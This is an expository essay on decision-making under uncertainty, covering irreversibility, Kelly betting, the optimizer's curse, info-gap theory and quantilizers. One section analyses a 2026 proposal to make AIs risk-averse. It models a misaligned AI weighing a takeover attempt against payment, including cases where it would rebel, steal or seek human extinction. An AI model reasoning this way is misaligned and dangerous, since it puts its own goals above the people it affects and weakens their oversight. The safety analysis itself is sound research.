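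The planner needs to know roughly what the news might be and how it would change the decision. The model also assumes that news arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption fails if the only way to learn how a valley responds to a dam is to build a small one, because the planner then learns nothing by waiting.

### Choices that are a matter of degree

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some of the results need changing when a planner can develop part of the land, as is usually possible. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, had already found a condition for telling which way better information shifts the first decision.

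In Epstein's model, a person chooses an amount x₁, receives a message about the future, and then chooses again. Let ξ be the set of probabilities the person holds after the message, and let J(x₁, ξ) be the highest expected value they can then reach. The slope of J with respect to x₁ measures how much a slightly larger first choice would be worth. If this slope is a convex function of ξ (it curves upwards), the prospect of better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is concave (it curves downwards), that prospect lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular information.

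Better information spreads out the beliefs a person may end up with but leaves their average the same. Spreading out the inputs of a function that curves upwards raises its average. In Epstein's example, a planner can pave farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. Once the information arrives, an extra acre of farmland is worth nothing if the planner wants to pave it anyway, and is worth its full advantage over highway if the planner wants to keep it. As the planner's beliefs shift towards keeping the acre, its value stays at zero and then rises, so it curves upwards. Better information therefore raises the acre's average value, and a planner who expects such information paves less now. Epstein showed that when a permanent choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never makes a person more willing to commit.

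His savings example can give the opposite result. Spending is the irreversible choice, because a person can't invest money they have already spent. Suppose a person has $1,000 to spend over three periods. Savings earn nothing in the first period, and in the second they either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chance. The result depends on the person's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If it is 1, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and if it is higher, each doubling is worth less than the one before.

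| Relative risk aversion | Saved in the first period, with no news to come | Saved in the first period, if the return will be known in time |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | $719 | $738 |
| 1 | $667 | $667 |
| 2 | $711 | $703 |

Knowing the return in time lets the person use their savings better, which is a reason to save more. It also means that less money will provide for the future just as well, which is a reason to spend more today. The second reason outweighs the first when relative risk aversion is above 1, and the person responds to better information by saving less. The change in this example is small, but it disproves any general rule that the prospect of learning favours restraint.

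Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that such exceptions to the irreversibility effect are rare. The effect is the tendency of better information to favour the more flexible first choice. In Epstein's savings formula, one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. In Narain and colleagues' simulations, which used a formula that separates the two, savings fell only when people strongly preferred even spending, whatever their attitude to risk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, reached the same conclusion about the cause. An authority that simply adds up benefits over the years, as most project appraisals do, has no such preference for evenness over time.

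They were less convincing about another of Epstein's examples, a firm that must order machines before it knows its product's price but can hire workers later. Epstein found that better information could make the order larger or smaller. Narain and colleagues replied that the firm chooses flexibility in both cases, because a large stock of machines is the flexible choice when workers can't replace them. They reached this result by measuring flexibility as the range of output the firm could produce. That measure is reasonable, but it means that keeping options open can require spending more at the start on capacity the firm may never use.

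### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Sometimes doing nothing closes off alternatives. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied lakes that receive sewage and other pollution. Nutrients in the water feed algae, and the damage may continue long after the pollution stops. Another species can permanently replace the lake trout.

Suppose a town will permanently lose its lake unless it starts treating its sewage now, at a cost of 20 million. It will later learn whether people value the lake a great deal or hardly at all, and the two are equally likely. In the first case, continuing the treatment brings a net benefit of 50 million. In the second, it loses another 20 million. If the town ignores what it will learn, treatment is worth −20 + ½ × 50 − ½ × 20 = −5 million, so it does nothing. If it takes into account that it can stop once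 it knows the lake has little value, treatment is worth −20 + ½ × 50 = 5 million, so it should start at once. The possibility of learning is a reason to act here because the town can use what it learns only if it has saved the lake.

Fisher and Hanemann call such a moment a critical period. They found that the argument is less clear if the damage is delayed. Suppose the lake can survive untreated until the town knows its value. If the town ignores learning, starting now is worth −5 million and waiting is worth 15 million. Allowing for learning adds 10 million to each, so the comparison doesn't change. In other cases of delayed or temporary damage, the prospect of learning can favour either acting early or waiting. Fisher and Hanemann expected it to favour early action more often than not, but thought that only case studies could settle this.

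Here, a choice is irreversible if reversing it would never be worthwhile, even if it is physically possible. A town could turn a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but if it expects never to want to, the mill is effectively permanent.

Delay can be irreversible in climate policy too, but so can action, because a government can't recover money it has sunk into cutting emissions, as the OECD chapter notes. Which loss is more serious depends on their size and timing, so a government can't decide whether to wait by considering the value of flexibility alone.

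### Repeated bets and the Kelly stake

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time, staking a fraction f of their current wealth on each bet. A win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the average multiple is 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f. This is highest when f = 1, so the gambler maximises expected wealth by staking everything every time.

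Staking everything on each of ten bets gives an expected wealth of $100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about $619. But the gambler has only a 0.6¹⁰ chance, about 0.6 percent, of winning all ten and ending with $102,400. In the other 99.4 percent of cases they have nothing and can't take any further bets, however good.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the rate at which wealth grows over a long run of bets. After W wins and L losses, the gambler has $100 × (1 + f)ᵂ(1 − f)ᴸ. Over many bets the share of wins settles near 60 percent, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, approaches

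g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero:

0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f) = 0, which gives 0.6 − 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.4f, and so f = 0.2.

The Kelly stake is therefore 20 percent of current wealth. For any even-money bet with a chance p of winning, the same steps give a fraction of 2p − 1. Many gamblers and investors deliberately stake only part of this amount, which is called fractional Kelly betting. The table shows what a gambler who starts with $100 would have after 100 bets with exactly the expected number of wins.

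| Stake | Growth per bet if the chance is 60% | Wealth after 60 wins in 100 | Growth per bet if the chance is 55% | Wealth after 55 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50% | $450 | 0.50% | $165 |
| 20% | 2.01% | $749 | −0.01% | $99 |
| 40% | −0.24% | $78 | −4.48% | $1 |

If the estimate of 60 percent is right, the half stake keeps about 75 percent of the growth rate. If the true chance is 55 percent, the full stake produces no growth and the half stake is the best one. Half Kelly also makes wealth fluctuate much less. When each bet is small compared with total wealth, a gambler at the full Kelly stake has about a 50 percent chance that their wealth will at some point fall to half its starting level. At half Kelly the chance is about 12.5 percent.

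Being unsure of the odds does not by itself justify the half stake for a gambler who wants the highest growth rate. The formula for growth depends only on the average of the chances the gambler considers possible. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 60 or 50 percent should use 55 percent, and so stake 10 percent of their wealth. Someone who thinks it equally likely to be 70 or 50 percent should use 60 percent and stake the full 20 percent. To justify a smaller stake, the gambler needs some reason to think the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, such as having picked this bet out of many because it looked the most profitable.

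### Why a little slack costs little

In the table, halving the stake gives up only a quarter of the growth. This is an example of a general result about smooth optima. Let V(x) be the value of choosing x, and let x* be the best choice. If the chooser departs from x* by a small amount h, the value is approximately

V(x* + h) ≈ V(x*) + V′(x*)h + ½V″(x*)h².

At the top of a smooth curve the slope V′(x*) is zero, so the middle term disappears, leaving a loss of ½|V″(x*)|h². This loss grows with the square of the departure h, so halving the departure cuts the loss to about a quarter. A gambler who bets a tenth less than the Kelly stake loses about 1 percent of the growth rate, and one who bets half the Kelly stake loses about 25 percent. The same reasoning explains why a fishery can harvest slightly below the maximum yield with little loss.

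Reducing a stake slightly can gain much more than it loses. Suppose the gambler stakes 18 percent instead of 20. If the chance of winning really is 60 percent, this lowers the growth rate by about 0.02 percentage points. If the chance is really 55 percent, it raises the growth rate by about 0.19 points, nine times as much. At 55 percent, a 20 percent stake is no longer optimal, so a small move towards the true optimum raises the growth rate roughly in proportion to its size. But if the true chance is 65 percent, the smaller stake is further from the optimum and lowers the growth rate by about 0.23 points. A slightly smaller stake is therefore good protection only if the gambler knows in which direction the estimate is likely to be wrong.

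In many choices, the benefit does not level off near its maximum. The land planner's benefits rise or fall in a straight line with the amount of development, so developing a tenth less than the best amount gives up a tenth of the advantage. Expected wealth in the betting example is also highest at an endpoint, staking everything. Staking 90 percent instead cuts the expected result of ten bets from $619 to $523, or about 15 percent.

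### Samuelson's objection

Over a long enough run, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction of their wealth. Some of Kelly's admirers concluded that every long-term investor should bet this way. The economist Paul Samuelson spent years arguing that this does not follow, including in a 1979 paper.

He accepted the mathematics but denied that being almost certain to finish ahead is the same as having the best prospects. Over ten bets, the Kelly stake has an expected result of $148, against $619 for staking everything. For someone who values every extra dollar equally, the rare fortune makes up for all the times they lose everything. This holds over a longer run too, because each further bet multiplies the chance of still having money by 0.6 but doubles the fortune, so the expected result keeps growing by 20 percent per bet.

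The Kelly stake can also be too bold. A person whose relative risk aversion is 2 gets the highest expected utility by staking about 10 percent of their wealth on each bet, however many bets there are. The full Kelly stake is best only for people who value every doubling of wealth equally. Kelly said the logarithm in his formula came from the way winnings multiply, not from how a gambler values money. This multiplication explains why the formula predicts growth so well, but, as Samuelson argued, it doesn't give anyone a reason to want the highest growth rate.

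Whether staking everything is a miscalculation depends on what the money is for. A utilitarian who spends it on one household should be cautious, since the first thousand dollars usually does more good there than the hundredth thousand. A donor whose gifts are tiny compared with the problem they address has much less reason for caution, because each extra dollar may do nearly as much good as the one before.

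### Caution in the utility function

Two gamblers may both stake 10 percent of their money for different reasons. One has calculated a best stake of 20 percent but keeps half as slack because the estimated odds may be wrong. The other trusts the odds completely and is maximising expected utility with a relative risk aversion of 2. If a long record shows that the chance of winning is 60 percent, the first gambler should move up to 20 percent, while the second has no reason to change. This kind of slack can be adjusted in response to evidence about errors, whereas caution in the utility function is permanent and reduces exposure to risk even when the calculation is sound.

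*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in June, proposes giving AI systems permanent caution of this kind. Its concern is an AI that turns out to have goals its developers never intended and sees a chance to seize control. The developers would offer to pay such an AI for cooperating. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, and thought it had an even chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe. The proposal is to train AIs so that extra resources quickly lose their value to them, following the formula

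u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of caution. However large w becomes, utility never rises above 1. Suppose α is 0.01, the AI gives a rebellion a 50 percent chance of success, and it believes that the developers would keep a promise of payment with a probability of 51 percent. Failure and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. The AI then prefers a payment of x dollars if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.50, which requires about $394. Spread out as a wage, this comes to about 10 cents a day. With α at one millionth, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, which the proposal considers affordable for a very capable system.

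Unlike a Kelly bettor, an AI with this utility function and α at 0.01 would stake about $20 on the 60 percent bet each time, whether it owned $100 or $1 million. If it would refuse each of a set of independent gambles separately, it would also refuse them all together, so it would not accept a risky bet on the grounds that a long enough series makes it safe.

The proposal uses the AI's caution to protect people from its goals, but it doesn't protect them from mistakes in its estimates. Suppose the AI overestimated its chances and gave a rebellion a 52 percent probability of success. If it expected to receive a payment with a probability of 51 percent, no payment would be large enough to dissuade it, because the expected utility could be at most 0.51. An AI with only the proposed utility function would therefore rebel, while one that also kept slack, in the sense of distrusting its own calculation,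 might still hold back.

Making an AI more cautious can also make it less safe. With α at 0.01, the AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to stealing $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. At the more cautious setting of 0.1, it would steal the $10. The authors also admit that caution learned in small gambles might not carry over to a real opportunity to take control, because nobody can safely train an AI on such an opportunity.

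The formula limits how high utility can go but not how low, so very bad outcomes can dominate the calculation. The proposal considers an AI that cares only about human welfare and values it according to this formula. Its developers tell it to do something that would almost certainly make people much better off but would slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. The AI might refuse even if the developers judged the risk well worth taking, and it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. The proposal therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

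## Mathematical results on errors in estimated values

The land planner and the gambler both knew the true odds. Most decision-makers have only estimates, and the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this tendency and proved that it occurs even when none of the estimates is biased. Still, avoiding the top-ranked option makes the result worse if all the estimates are equally reliable.

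### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Smith and Winkler take an option's true value to be the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money. A real analysis produces an estimate V, which may be above or below the true value μ. The estimates are unbiased if, for each option, these errors would average zero over many analyses. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The proof takes four steps:

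1. V(c) is at least V(b), because c has the highest estimate.
2. μ(c) is at most μ(b), because b is truly the best.
3. It follows that V(c) − μ(c) is at least V(b) − μ(b).
4. The errors have no influence on which option is b, so V(b) − μ(b) averages zero. V(c) − μ(c) therefore averages zero or more.

The disappointment, V(c) − μ(c), is the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate. Its average is zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option.

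Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With two options it is 0.56, and with ten it is 1.54. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20 million, someone who chose the project with the highest estimate from three equally good ones would overestimate its value by about 17 million on average.

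Errors that affect all the options equally do less harm. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen option's estimate is too low as often as it is too high.

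### Disappointment and loss

When three options are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm, but relying on that estimate can, for example by borrowing money against it. The choice itself can cause a loss only if the options differ, as in the table, where the three true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment | Average value lost by not picking the best |
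|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. The lower figure results from comparing the chosen option's estimate with the value of the truly best option instead of the chosen option's own value. The uncorrected figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim (2019) reprinted them in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

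Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, examine the same distinction in experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the best performer. They call the lost value "regret" and show that it equals the difference between the two kinds of overestimate. For a gap of 1, regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. Regret depends only on which option one picks, so correcting the estimates can reduce it only by changing the pick. In their simulations with two treatments, picking the one with the higher uncorrected estimate limited regret best, unless the treatments were equally good, in which case the choice made no difference.

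Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. In his example, someone makes the best available choice at each branch of a decision tree, then uses the estimates for those choices to value the whole tree. Each choice may be sensible, but the resulting value is too high.

An inflated total can still cause a bad decision earlier in the tree. Suppose a planner is deciding whether to keep a piece of land free for one of two later uses. Both uses are truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner values the later choice at the higher of the two estimates, that value will be 0.56 on average. A planner who calculates quasi-option value from noisy estimates can therefore overstate it, in which case the optimizer's curse leads to too much waiting.

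### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before doing the analysis. Statisticians call this earlier expectation a prior. Suppose that the true values of projects of a certain kind have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and that the estimates have errors with a variance of σ². If both follow normal curves, Bayes' rule gives

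revised estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the errors get larger. Suppose that projects of this kind are worth 100 million on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 20 million. Then w = 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. A project estimated at 150 million gets a revised estimate of 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110 million, because most of its apparent advantage over the average was probably error.

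If the prior is correct, choosing the option with the highest revised estimate leads to no disappointment on average. The revised estimate is the average true value of an option, given all the evidence the analyst has seen. The analyst uses only that evidence to choose, so choosing introduces no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes this argument and adds that, on average, the resulting choices are at least as good as those based on the raw estimates.

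The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. An analyst who assumes that true values could be almost anything will give each estimate a weight close to 1 and hardly change it. Smith and Winkler suggested estimating the prior mean partly from the average of all the estimates. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a method that adjusts the shrinkage for each online experiment, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

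Analysts can also avoid biased forecasts without a prior by using one part of their data to choose an option and another part to predict its value. Errors in the second part didn't affect the choice, so they don't bias the forecast for the chosen option. But this leaves less data for choosing, which makes a mistaken choice more likely. Splitting the data therefore isn't worthwhile if the decision is permanent and nobody needs an accurate forecast.

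### When all the errors are equally large

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if the same prior applies to every option and all the estimates are equally noisy. The formula then moves every estimate the same proportion of the way towards the same mean, so the highest estimate remains the highest. The authority, firm or donor should expect less from the top option than its original estimate, but still choose it.

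If the true values and the errors both follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weight is ½. The winner's true value is then, on average, half its estimate.

| Options examined | Average estimate of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

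Examining 1,000 options instead of 10 doubles the disappointment, but it also doubles the true value of the option chosen. Someone who stops at 10 to avoid disappointment gives up 1.20 in true value on average. Stopping there may still make sense if each option is expensive to examine, but that is Simon's reason for satisficing, and it has nothing to do with protection against error. (The result also depends on the errors being normal, because with heavy-tailed errors further search may bring little or no gain.)

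Choosing the runner-up doesn't help either. Among 10 options, the second-highest estimate averages 1.42, and that option's true value averages 0.71. Choosing it lowers the average disappointment from 1.09 to 0.71, but it also lowers the average true value by 0.38. It makes a bad outcome more likely too, since the chance of a true value below 0 is about 6 percent for an option with an estimate of 2.18 and about 16 percent for one with an estimate of 1.42. When estimates are equally noisy, therefore, the optimizer's curse is no reason to prefer an option with a lower estimate.

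### When some estimates are less reliable

If the sizes of the errors differ, each option needs its own weight, and the ranking can change. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first was labelled 50, which was almost exact. The other nine each held 45 coins, but each label was off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A strict optimiser would take the box labelled 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

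A player could avoid this mistake without opening any boxes. The nine noisy labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore 5/71.5, or about 0.07, and the estimate for the box labelled 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4. This is less than 50, so the player should take the box labelled 50.

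Adding the nine noisy boxes cost the strict optimiser five coins. A person who can't judge which estimates are unreliable, or won't correct for it, therefore has some reason to leave poorly understood options out of the comparison. This reason doesn't apply to someone who shrinks the estimates correctly, because extra options can't make their choice worse on average.

The valley authority's estimates also differed in reliability. Each percentage point of error in the chance of wet decades changes the dam's estimated value by 1.4 million but the small plant's by only 0.3 million. Suppose the authority's thirty-year record gives a 70 percent chance, the regional average is 50 percent, and the authority weights the two equally. Its revised estimate is then 60 percent, which makes the dam worth 94 million and the small plant 98 million, so a maximiser builds the small plant. The small plant ranks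 above the dam at any estimate below about 64 percent.

However, shrinkage can favour the project with the less reliable estimate when all the estimates are below average. Suppose that projects are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that two available projects are each estimated at 60. If the error in the first estimate has a standard deviation of 5, shrinkage raises that estimate to 68. If the error in the second has a standard deviation of 20, shrinkage raises it to 92. The second project is the better choice because its low estimate is more likely to be due to error.

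### When one option is known and safe

Often one option needs no estimating, such as keeping an arrangement whose value people already know from experience. Let s be the value of that option. A new project is better on average if its revised estimate is above s. Rearranging the shrinkage formula shows that the project's raw estimate must be higher than s by more than

(σ²/τ²) × (s − m).

Suppose the existing arrangement is worth 100, while new projects are worth 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 20, the required margin is 1 × (100 − 80) = 20, and the authority should reject any project with an estimate below 120. If the errors have a standard deviation of 40, the margin is four times as large, at 80, and a project needs an estimate of at least 180. An authority that turned down a project with an estimate of 170 would then be maximising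 expected value, although an outsider might conclude that it was accepting less than the best.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, made this argument about firms. If managers would prefer the status quo to a randomly chosen innovation, and their valuations of innovations contain random errors, they should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than the status quo. The more successful the firm, the larger the margin should be, just as a higher s raises the margin in the formula.

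If the existing arrangement is worse than the average new project, the margin becomes negative. With s at 100, m at 110 and equal variances, a project with an estimate of 95 is worth 102.5 on average after shrinkage, so the authority should accept it even though its estimate is below the value of the existing arrangement. A struggling firm may therefore have reason to take risks that a successful one should refuse.

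If the new project would be irreversible, s should also include the value of keeping the choice open, which raises the margin further.

Berman and colleagues describe how correcting for the optimizer's curse can leave a company unable to tell whether a genuine improvement justifies the cost of switching. Once a company has already improved its product, most proposed changes make no difference. If it tests ten useless changes, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the best will appear to be an improvement of 1.54 on average. The usual corrections reduce this figure but also make the estimate less precise.

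### Info-gap theory

Shrinkage requires a prior, and Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, questions where its probabilities would come from. He developed info-gap theory for decisions in which people have an estimate but no idea how wrong it might be. The method calculates how large an error each option could tolerate and still deliver what the decision-maker needs.

The decision-maker starts with an estimate V for each option and a scale s, which measures how sensitive that option is to error. (This s has nothing to do with the safe option above.) If the error is at most h units, the true value of the option lies between V − hs and V + hs. The decision-maker doesn't know h and doesn't assign probabilities to it. They do set a required value q, which the chosen option must deliver. The robustness of an option is the largest h at which its worst possible value still reaches q.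 The worst value is V − hs, and setting it equal to q gives

robustness = (V − q)/s.

If V is less than q, the option fails even when its estimate is exactly right, so its robustness is zero. Robust satisficing means choosing the most robust option.

Suppose option A has an estimate of 100 and loses 10 for each unit of error, while option B has an estimate of 80 and loses 2.

| Required value | Error that A tolerates | Error that B tolerates | More robust option |
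|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | (100 − 70)/10 = 3 | (80 − 70)/2 = 5 | B |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Equal |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | A |

A decision-maker who needs 70 should give up 20 of estimated value and choose B. One who needs 90 should choose A, because B can't deliver 90 unless its estimate is too low. An option whose estimate equals the requirement has no robustness. The difference between what decision-makers expect and what they require therefore protects them, and a lower requirement increases that difference for every option.

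The valley authority could apply the method to the chance of wet decades, counting each percentage point as a unit of error. If it requires 80 million, the dam meets the requirement for errors of up to (108 − 80)/1.4 = 20 points, while the small plant meets it even if the chance of wet decades is zero. The actual error was 30 points, so the dam would have fallen short. The small plant is more robust for any requirement below about 99 million, but an authority that insisted on 100 million would choose the dam.

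Info-gap theory doesn't determine what the requirement should be. Sometimes circumstances fix it, as when a firm must earn enough to pay its debts or a bridge must carry a given load. A utilitarian usually has no such threshold, because more welfare is always better. If the authority chooses 80 million arbitrarily, its choice of the small plant is arbitrary too.

Ben-Haim proves that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. It is enough, for example, that each true value follows a normal curve centred on its estimate, with a standard deviation proportional to s. If the standard deviation is c × s, then

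chance of meeting the requirement = Φ(robustness/c),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given number. Greater robustness then always means a greater chance of success, so the decision-maker can find the option most likely to succeed without knowing c.

This result is useful, but the decision-maker still needs a prior. The result assumes that true values are centred on the estimates. The shrinkage formula shows that this is usually too optimistic for the highest of several noisy estimates, so the decision-maker may have to shrink the estimates before calculating robustness.

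It also treats success as all that matters. With c equal to 2 and a requirement of 70, A fails about 6.7 percent of the time and B about 0.6 percent. Choosing B lowers the average value by 20 and the chance of failure by about 6 percentage points. That is worthwhile for a maximiser only if failure brings a loss of more than about 330 beyond the shortfall already included in the averages. An irreversible disaster could easily cause a loss that large, but the comparison requires knowing c, which info-gap theory was meant to make unnecessary.

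### Sniedovich's criticism

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued for years that info-gap theory does not suit the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim recommends it. He set out the case in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) and elsewhere, and has called the theory "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that robustness is local. The calculation starts at the estimate and works outwards until the option first fails to meet the requirement, and what would happen beyond that point has no effect on the result. But if the uncertainty is severe, the truth may be far from the estimate.

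For example, suppose the requirement is 70 and option D is worth 80 unless the error is between 1 and 2 units, when it is worth 69. D's robustness is 1, because that is where it first falls short, so A, with a robustness of 3, ranks higher under robust satisficing. But if the error is 8 units, A is worth 20 and D is worth 80. Robustness also doesn't measure how badly an option fails, which makes it risky to rely on when some failures are irreversible.

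Sniedovich's other objection is that the theory is not new. He showed that its robustness calculation can be written as a form of the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim denies that his method is a worst-case analysis. He argues that if errors can be of any size, there may be no worst case to compare. Both A and B could then lose any amount, and maximin could not rank them. His method measures only how much error each option can withstand.

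The numbers for A and B show how close the two rules are. If the error can't exceed 2 units, A's worst value is 80 and B's is 76, so A is the maximin choice. If the limit is 5 units, the worst values are 50 and 70, so the choice is B. The maximin preference changes at 2.5 units, where both options have a worst value of 75, and the robust satisficing preference changes at the same point. Maximin requires a limit on the error, while robust satisficing requires a minimum acceptable value. Sniedovich is right about the mathematical relationship, but Ben-Haim's version is more convenient for someone who knows what value they need but not how large the error might be.

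The locality objection is more serious. Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the estimate is the best information available, so it is useful to know how far wrong it could be before the plan fails. This reply is reasonable when an option's value falls steadily as the error grows, as it does for A, B and both of the valley authority's plans. When the value can change abruptly, the decision-maker should examine the whole range of possible errors. This would be easy in the valley, since the chance of wet decades must be between 0 and 100 percent.

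Bayesians object more generally that a person who sensibly chooses B over A is behaving as if they had assigned probabilities to the errors. Their argument relies on a result that holds under fairly broad conditions: a decision rule that no other rule can improve on in every respect makes the same choices as maximising expected utility with some prior, or comes as close to it as one likes. Info-gap theory may still help someone who can't state the probabilities, but any good choice it leads them to is one that a maximiser could also make.

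### The satisficer's curse

Someone who accepts the first option that is good enough is still prone to overestimating its value. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) defines the curse as a systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. Marks considers it more general than the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated what they bought.

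The satisficer's curse can arise even when there is only one option and it is compared only with a standard. Suppose a project is truly worth 0, its estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and a firm approves it only if the estimate is above 1. The firm approves it about 16 percent of the time. When it does, the estimate averages 1.53, so the expected disappointment is 1.53.

Suppose that a satisficer examines options one at a time, with standard normal true values and errors, and accepts the first with an estimate of at least 1. On average, the accepted option has an estimate of 1.83 and a true value of 0.92, which is below both its estimate and the threshold of 1. A satisficer who wants each accepted option to have an expected true value of at least 1 should require an estimate of at least 2.

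Despite the satisficer's curse, the satisficer does well for the amount of searching involved. The rule requires examining about four options on average. Someone who examined exactly four and chose the highest estimate would get an average true value of only 0.73. The satisficer does better because, like the house seller with an acceptance price, they can stop early when they find something good and keep looking when they don't.

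Robust satisficing has a similar weakness. Suppose an engineer compares ten designs whose true values all equal the required value of 70, using estimates with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 85. If the engineer uses a scale s of 10, the winning design will appear to tolerate an error of about 1.5s, although it has no margin. The engineer could correct for this by shrinking the estimates first, but that requires the prior that info-gap theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

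## Mathematical results on choosing at random among the better options

Shrinkage and robust satisficing both end with a single option, so an undetected error in that option can decide the result. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed choosing at random from a set of good options instead. She had in mind AI systems whose instructions omit something people care about. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market profits regardless of whether its trades cause a crash.

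### How a quantilizer works

Taylor called her procedure a quantilizer. It uses a base distribution, a proxy objective and a fraction q. The base distribution is a set of ordinary actions with their probabilities, assumed to be acceptably safe. The proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal.

Suppose a hospital wants software to choose how to shorten its waiting list. The hospital knows how often its managers have taken each of four actions, and it scores each action by how much the list would shrink.

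| Action | How often managers take it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strike patients off without treating them | 0.1% | 100 |
| Open weekend clinics | 4.9% | 60 |
| Reorganise appointments | 15% | 40 |
| Change very little | 80% | 10 |

With q at 10 percent, the quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by score.
2. Go down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to 10 percent. The top two actions supply 5 percent, so the other 5 percent comes out of the 15 percent for reorganising appointments.
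3. Divide each of these amounts by 10 percent to get the new probabilities: 1 percent for striking patients off, 49 percent for weekend clinics and 50 percent for reorganising appointments.
4. Pick an action at random with these probabilities.

A maximiser would strike patients off every time. A quantilizer with q at 100 percent copies the managers, and as q falls towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that managers ever take.

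### Why the expected cost has a limit

Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions above the cut-off get D(a)/q and those below it get nothing. The action at the cut-off gets only what is left over, which can't be more than D(a)/q, because its full base probability would bring the total to q or beyond. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

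Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out and which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × the expected cost under the base distribution.

At 10 percent, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the managers', and at 1 percent it is at most 100 times. Anyone relying on these limits needs only a reason to think that the hidden harm is low on average when people act as they usually do, and doesn't have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

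The following results are for the case where striking patients off does a hidden harm of 1,000, because some of them die, and the other actions do no hidden harm.

| Procedure | Chance of striking patients off | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the managers (q = 100%) | 0.1% | 17.0 | 1 | 16.0 |
| Quantilize, q = 10% | 1% | 50.4 | 10 | 40.4 |
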